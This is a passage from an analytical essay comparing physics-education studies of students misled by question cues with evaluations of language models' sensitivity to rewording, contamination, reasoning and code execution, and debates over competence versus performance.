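Most of the models mainly became more willing to answer. GPT-3.5-turbo attempted about 32 more questions per hundred but got only three more right. A prompt that forbade it to decline might have done as well. GPT-4.1 provides the best evidence of recovered knowledge, because it gained 2.4 points with almost no extra wrong answers, but a gain that small could be noise. GPT-4o, by contrast, declined more often.

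A better test would compare self-paraphrasing against two controls, an instruction to always answer and an equal amount of unrelated writing before the answer. It would still differ from the student exercises, because SimpleQA questions test factual recall and have no deliberately misleading cue. Paraphrasing a question also gives the model no reason to revise its first idea, and the paraphrase may repeat a misreading of the question.

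Longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity to check its work. Faghih and colleagues tested six Qwen3 models on four benchmarks, with and without this reasoning. On average, reasoning made the models more accurate and more consistent across paraphrases, but many answers still changed with the wording.

A gain from reasoning is weak evidence of recognition failure because the extra steps can also help a model correct arithmetic, keep track of quantities or build a method from scratch. An evaluator could compare the gain on target questions with the gain on equally hard questions that have no misleading cue. If reasoning helps equally on both, the extra computation is enough to explain the gain. If it helps mainly on the target questions, the model was more likely accepting a first idea that it was able to reject.

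An evaluator can also adapt Kellar's invitation to reconsider by asking the model to check its answer. The evaluator would have to ask after right answers as well as wrong ones, because a request made only after mistakes would reveal that the answer was wrong. As with the students, changes from right to wrong matter as well as corrections. A model that treats any such request as a sign of error will correct some wrong answers but also abandon right ones, and it may do this without recalling any principle.

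### Practice on varied wording

Physics education researchers often recommend varied practice, but the studies of student remedies above tested help given while students worked on a problem. Lin and Singh found that many students fitted the new problem superficially to the solved one. In their earlier study, they had proposed giving students two solved problems with different details, so that copying either one would fail. Speirs and colleagues suggest repeating their kind of prompt over one or two semesters until students question their first ideas without being prompted. They say they did not measure any lasting effect.

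Developers can run this experiment on a model by training it further on reworded questions. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) first trained a small model to write the paraphrases. They initially rewarded it for varying the wording of a factual question while keeping the meaning. In a second stage, they rewarded it only if the paraphrase also caused another model to answer incorrectly when that model had answered the original question correctly.

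The resulting paraphrases were harder for small models than for a strong one. On TruthfulQA questions that each model had originally answered correctly, a single paraphrase led Qwen2.5-3B to a wrong answer 48% of the time and GPT-5 6% of the time. When each question was paraphrased five times, at least one version caused a wrong answer on 87% of the questions for Qwen2.5-3B and 15% for GPT-5.

These rates depend on another language model, DeepSeek-V3, which judged whether each paraphrase kept the meaning. A paraphrase writer rewarded for causing errors may learn to change the meaning in ways the judge fails to detect. Yu and colleagues report further analyses that they take as evidence against this explanation. Ordinary noise also counts as failure, because the test starts only from correct answers.

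Yu and colleagues then trained models on the paraphrases and found that accuracy on reworded questions improved. This shows that training can reduce sensitivity to wording, but not why the untrained model failed. The model may have learned a missing fact, strengthened a weak one, or learned to ignore irrelevant differences in wording. To tell these apart, an evaluator would need to test paraphrases of facts that the model had already recalled correctly and that were absent from the further training, because improvement on those could not come from learning the answers.

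LPDS comes closer to such a test for mathematics, because training Llama-3.1-8B on variants it had missed also improved its performance on templates left out of the training. The model must have learned something more general than the answers. It might have become better at recognising when a method applies, or just at calculating.

### Letting a computer do the sums

The effect of code execution, in which a computer runs a program the model wrote, is simpler to interpret. For phi-2, it closed the performance gap between the original and renumbered GSM8K problems. Rewriting the prompt's examples in plain language did not, so a change of format alone does not explain the result.

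The closest equivalent of code execution for a student is a calculator. A student who sets up a sum correctly but gets the right answer only with a calculator knows which operations to use but lacks reliable arithmetic. The same holds for phi-2 on the problems it solved only with code execution, as long as writing a program did not also help it choose the operations. An evaluator could check this by having the model write the program and then work out the result itself, without running it. If the model still fails, the computer's arithmetic made the difference.

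Code execution therefore suggests that these errors come from a missing or unreliable procedure rather than a failure to recognize which calculation is needed, because it would not help a test-taker who chose the wrong calculation. A program that multiplies the coefficient of static friction by the normal force to find the friction on Singh's parked car returns the same wrong answer every time, and so does one that subtracts the five small kiwis from the total.

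## What the cases share and how students and models differ

The student and model tests all keep part of a question the same and change the rest. When a test-taker gets only one version right, the evaluator still has to find out whether it had the knowledge and whether its answer would have changed even if the question had not. The table compares ten designs on these points.

| Design | What stays the same | What changes | Separate check of knowledge | Measure of noise | What a split answer supports |
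|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's car on a slope | Principle and answer | Cable or friction, plus unneeded coefficients | Partial: the cable question does not test the limit on friction | None | A cue to the wrong formula, with or without the knowledge to reject it |
| Kellar and Heron's pulses | Springs and principles | The quantity asked for, plus a tempting width | Screening and bug questions | None | Recognition failure in some students who passed both checks |
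| Liu and colleagues' question banks | Principle | Story, numbers and unknown | None | None | Unequal difficulty, noise or a faulty question |
| Mirzadeh and colleagues' renumbered problems | Solution steps | Names and numbers | Published original only | Partial: 50 variants, but one attempt at each original | Harder arithmetic, contamination or brittleness |
| Thakur and colleagues' rewordings | Intended answer | Wording and layout | Published original only | None | Sensitivity to any edit, or a faulty variant |
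| Faghih and colleagues' paraphrases | Meaning | Wording | Published original only | Repeats of the same wording | An effect of wording, if splits outnumber those between repeats |
| Kim and colleagues' exam questions | Facts needed | How openly the case matches the facts | Facts in the prompt, which also act as a hint | None | Little, unless the model fails even with the facts |
| Abdaljalil and colleagues' science pairs | Solution steps | The science and its facts | None | None | Little, because chance gives much the same pattern |
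| Golikov and colleagues' disguised problems | Mathematics and answer | Order and layout of the text | Published original only | 8 or 16 attempts | Failed decoding, a refusal or brittleness |
| Zeevi and colleagues' laboratory puzzle | Logic of the clues | Formulas or reports, with or without a cue | The same cases as formulas | Partial: reports without the cue | Recognition failure, if only the misleading version fails |

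Kellar and Heron checked the knowledge with questions the test-taker was unlikely to have seen, and Faghih and colleagues repeated each question to measure noise, but no design in the table does both.

Average scores hide much of the inconsistency in models' answers, as they did for the students who took the same physics test twice. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih and colleagues found that paraphrasing typically changed a model's average accuracy by 0 to 5 points, but models gave conflicting answers within up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases.

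### A test-taker without a memory

A student who has just solved the cable question may remember it when the friction question comes. A model keeps nothing from one prompt to the next unless the new prompt includes the earlier text. An evaluator can therefore ask the target question before the screening question, after it or alone, and repeat each version hundreds of times.

A model can answer the same pair of questions many times, so one pair can show more about a model than about a student who answers each question once. The student's result is one of four right-or-wrong combinations, while the model's runs give an estimated probability of success on each question. Suppose a model is right in 95 of 100 runs on the screening question and 20 of 100 on the target. The standard errors are about 2 and 4 percentage points, so noise can't explain the gap. If the counts were 60 and 50, half of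 all pairs of runs would have one right answer and one wrong, yet the two questions might be equally hard for the model. But a hundred runs on one pair are still evidence about only that pair, just as 50 variants of one toy problem are evidence about only one template.

Repeated attempts can also show whether a change has left a model unable to solve some tasks or only made it less consistent. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives an example with ten tasks and four attempts at each. At first, the model solves nine tasks on every attempt and never solves the tenth, so the share solved at least once and the share solved every time are both 90%. If it becomes unable to solve three of the nine, both shares fall to 60%. If it can still solve all nine but none of them every time, the share solved at least once stays at 90% and the share solved every time falls to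 zero. Four attempts may be too few to tell these cases apart, though, because a model with a one-in-four chance of solving a task will fail all four attempts 32% of the time and appear unable to solve it.

A student who passes the screening question has just used the knowledge, so forgetting is an unlikely reason for missing the target question a minute later. A model that gets the two questions in separate prompts has no memory of the first when it answers the second, so a failure to recall the knowledge is harder to rule out.

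Student percentages describe a class as a whole. The 61% and 17% for Singh's car come from 272 people, and nobody knows how many of them would have answered differently the next day. But students within a class differ, so Kellar could compare more and less reflective students, and Speirs and colleagues could compare those who had passed a screening question with those who had failed it. An evaluator testing a single model can't make such comparisons and has to compare questions, settings or other models instead.

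A model's boundaries are also harder to define than a student's. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the mathematical function that scores each possible next token. They treat the prompt, the temperature and any content filters as conditions of the test rather than parts of the model. On this view, if a filter blocks a scrambled competition problem, we learn nothing about the model's mathematical ability. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out that a capacity missing from the bare model may appear once it has tools, as happened when phi-2 could run its programs. Researchers who report that "the model" failed should therefore specify which of these systems they tested.

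Models have also read far more than students have. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man called Kevin who reliably tells Ming vases from forgeries because he has memorised every vase in the test, though he may be unable to detect forgeries otherwise. Similarly, a model that has memorised a published screening question may answer it correctly without having the knowledge it tests. If the model then misses a new target question because it lacks that knowledge, the evaluator will wrongly diagnose recognition failure. Using a new screening question therefore matters at least as much as using a new target question.

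It is hard to settle how new a test problem needs to be. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) note in *Deflating Deflationism* that a familiar problem with new names might still count as contaminated. They add that people's scores on reasoning tests also depend heavily on what they have seen before, so requiring complete novelty would hold models to a standard that people don't meet.

### Does the cue predict the wrong answer?

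On Singh's friction question, the students' wrong answers clustered on 11,700 N, the value the misleading formula gives. An evaluator can check a model for the same pattern by solving the question the way the cue suggests and writing down the result before giving the model the question.

The next step is to change the problem so that the predicted wrong answer changes but the correct answer does not. Lowering the coefficient of static friction from 0.90 to 0.70 changes the formula's result from 11,700 N to about 9,100 N, while the correct answer stays at 7,500 N. If a model's wrong answers change with the coefficient, the coefficient is causing them. The evaluator should also count how often the model gives the predicted answer when the cue is absent. In the laboratory puzzle, 34 of Claude Opus 5's 35 wrong answers were the runner-up when the reports contained the cue, compared with 1 of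 10 when they did not.

Identical wrong answers can have causes other than the cue, so it is important both to change the numbers and to remove the cue. At temperature zero, a model may repeat an arbitrary error every time it gets the same prompt. If the answer key is wrong, a model's correct answer will be marked wrong in every run. GPT-5.2 chose the same wrong option on the question about the drone and the boat in all 30 runs, apparently because it had misread the picture.

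If a model's success comes from contamination, it should answer the published version of a question even after the question is changed. For example, a model that has memorised the toy problem should still answer 14 when new numbers make the answer 90. Grzankowski and colleagues describe an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says that the injured boy is "my son". The usual answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave that answer even when the riddle said that the mother had died.

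Cues that mislead students may not mislead models. On the relative-motion test, none of the wrong options that GPT-5.2 favoured was the students' most common mistake. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested models on counterintuitive probability problems and added fallacious justifications for wrong answers. The justifications misled models most when they came from another model's wrong answer rather than from the researchers. Evaluators would probably find better cues by drawing them from models' own errors in a trial run and then testing them on new questions.

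Puzzles like the bat and ball resemble this test, but in *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) the models were playing people with assigned profiles, so a tempting wrong answer may be a good imitation of a person rather than the model's own mistake. On one set of such puzzles, people gave the tempting answer 41.1% of the time and some other wrong answer 22.8% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the tempting answer 25.5% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave it once in 2,400 responses across the study. Turning off Claude Sonnet 5's reasoning removed most of its tempting answers, whereas one would expect more of them if they came from haste. GPT-5.6 Sol's near-perfect record may be partly due to how well known such puzzles are.

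Even a clean result doesn't show whether the test-taker lacked the knowledge or failed to use it. *BrainBench* (2026) includes riddles with an unstated physical constraint, such as whether to walk to a nearby car wash, and models averaged 40% on these. The paper attributes the failures to knowledge that the models have but do not activate. This is plausible for the car wash, since a model can surely state that the car has to be there. For a less obvious fact, the evaluator would have to ask the model about it directly to find out whether it has the knowledge.

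### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished what a speaker knows (competence) from what the speaker does (performance). A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Someone who gets lost in a sentence with several nested clauses may know the grammar but run out of working memory.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues for making the same allowance for machines. He draws on research on infants, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity but look longer at an object that floats without support than at a supported one. Their poor motor control hides what they know.

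The same method can confirm that a capacity is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Signing doesn't require a human vocal tract, so his failure was much stronger evidence of a missing capacity than the failure to speak.

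In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) apply the distinction to language models. They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, which avoids the question of whether a model "knows" anything. They complain that researchers readily doubt a model's successes but take its failures at face value. They also describe three kinds of obstacle that can hide competence.

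Three things can make a model fail at a task even when it has the relevant ability. The first is a demand unrelated to that ability. For example, a model may choose wrongly when asked whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is the better sentence, yet assign the correct one a higher probability. The second is too little computation, as when a model has to answer without writing out any steps. The third is interference between processes inside the model. Small networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, had already formed a general method but still made errors because memorised answers interfered with it.

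Of these, interference is closest to recognition failure, in which a cue prompts one line of reasoning that crowds out a better one. The evidence for interference comes from small networks trained on a single task. It shows that interference can happen in a network, but not whether it explains large language models' errors.

Researchers often disagree about what counts as an obstacle. In one kind of puzzle, A B C becomes A B E, and the solver has to change M N O in the same way, to M N Q. Webb and colleagues found that models could match average human performance on these puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, saw scores fall and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which models do badly without a program. Millière and Rathkopf think this difficulty with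 counting could explain the lower scores.

Their rule is that a demand counts as an obstacle only if it is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. For example, decoding a zigzag cipher is independent of competition mathematics, and adding 71, 47 and 30 is independent of choosing to add them. The rule is harder to apply to friction. Recognizing that a parked car calls for a balance of forces, even when the question supplies a coefficient, is a large part of what physics teachers mean by understanding mechanics. A student who balances forces only when the question gives no coefficient has some of that competence, but it would be too generous to treat the student's failures on the other questions as mere slips in performance.

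### When unreliable use counts against a capability

Grzankowski and colleagues set out the opposing argument, though they think it proves less than its supporters hope. In their example, a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The best explanation is that the student never learned arithmetic and perhaps memorised the tutor's questions. By the same reasoning, if a model fails when a question changes slightly, we should be less confident that its earlier successes came from the capability being tested.

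The strength of this argument depends on how the model fails. The student in the example fell to chance, while Gemma2-9b-it fell from 87% on the original grade-school problems to 79% on the renumbered ones. That smaller drop suggests, at most, that the capability is partial. Isolated failures are even weaker evidence, because people have them too. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the story is about Noah, and nobody infers that they can't tell Moses from Noah.

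*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against a double standard. Researchers may demand near-perfect scores before they credit a model with a competence, but excuse people's mistakes as irrelevant to what people know.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger version of the argument, which challenges the screening question itself. An exam contains only a few of the possible questions about a concept. Exams work for people because they misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, so a small set of questions can rule out all of them. If models misunderstand in other ways, a model can pass the same questions without understanding the concept.

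Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When the models had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time at producing an example and 40% of the time at editing one. They were wrong about 27% of the time when deciding whether something was an example. The published failure rate for that task is 55% because the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 100%. When a model had also used a concept correctly several times, it was only modestly more likely to succeed later, so adding a few screening questions might not solve the problem.

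The seven models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and the comparison with people rests on examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept would not make. More importantly, they assume that a person who can define a concept can also use it. Physics education research gives many reasons to doubt that. Many of Singh's students, for example, chose a correct force diagram for the car and then gave a frictional force that contradicted it. Asking for a definition is therefore a poor way to screen either students or models for the ability to use a concept. A gap between stating and using a concept does not show that a model misunderstands it in a way people don't, although particular errors may.

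Other evidence does point to capabilities that are real but partial. van Duijn and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden text was a likely English sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one, even though the decoding rule doesn't depend on the sentence's content. Reasoning models do much better, but the likelihood of the sentence still affects their accuracy.

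Some of the disagreement comes from using "capability" without defining it. *Position* (2025), which calls for a theory of capability in AI evaluation, identifies this as a general fault of benchmarks. Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried", a word they define for machines. They reject the simpler idea that reliable success under some set of conditions is enough, because the prompt can supply the answer. A model told to output 57 whatever it is asked will answer 23 + 34 correctly without doing any addition. The solved copies of the kiwi problem were a milder case of the prompt helping in this way, and an instruction to check the answer would give away much less.

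### If there is no single thing to know

Both sides of this debate assume that a test-taker has, partly has or lacks a single capability. On the knowledge-in-pieces account, there may be no such capability. The student who balances forces for the cable and multiplies by a coefficient for friction is using different ideas because the questions activate different ideas, not failing to retrieve a stored copy of Newton's first law. The law is a physicist's description of what a well-organised set of these ideas achieves.

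Grzankowski and colleagues raise a similar difficulty about how finely to divide capacities. If the capacity is "balancing forces", the student has it and failed to use it, but if it is "balancing forces when the question gives a coefficient", the student lacks it. We can reclassify any recognition failure as missing knowledge by describing the capacity more narrowly.

The distinction between recognition failure and missing knowledge can still be kept as a prediction about which aid will help. Diagnosing recognition failure means predicting that the test-taker will improve after a prompt that teaches nothing new, such as a reason to distrust the cue, and by more than those who failed the screening question. Diagnosing missing knowledge means predicting that only teaching will help. Neither prediction requires a stored principle, and both can be true to a degree. Someone still has to judge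 which prompts teach nothing, and that judgement can be wrong.

The two boxes on rough surfaces illustrate this for students. On the competence view, students who had passed the screening question could balance forces, but the coefficients distracted them. A critic can reply that many of them missed the ordinary version, and that outside the experiment nobody will warn them about irrelevant coefficients. On the knowledge-in-pieces account, the coefficients activated an idea about roughness, and the warning let students use a different idea. All three views are consistent with the finding that the warning helped students who had passed the screening question and made almost no difference to those who had failed. That finding gives teachers good reason to have the first group practise doubting the cue and to teach the second group how forces balance.

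Claude Opus 5's results on the laboratory puzzle can be read in the same three ways. It did very well on the formulas, so it had the computational capacity. It missed most of the misleading reports, so a biologist who wanted help with such reports could fairly call the capability partial. Or the reports may have activated associations about biology that the formulas did not. The results also fit the prediction about aid. The model gave far more right answers when one extra sentence in the prompt asked it to state the problem formally first, though that sentence revealed none of the solution.

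This case has no equivalent of the students who failed the screening question, because Claude Opus 5 solved almost every case when it was written as formulas. A weaker model that often fails the formulas could serve as that equivalent. If the extra sentence helped the weaker model just as much, the sentence would probably be supplying part of the solution after all.
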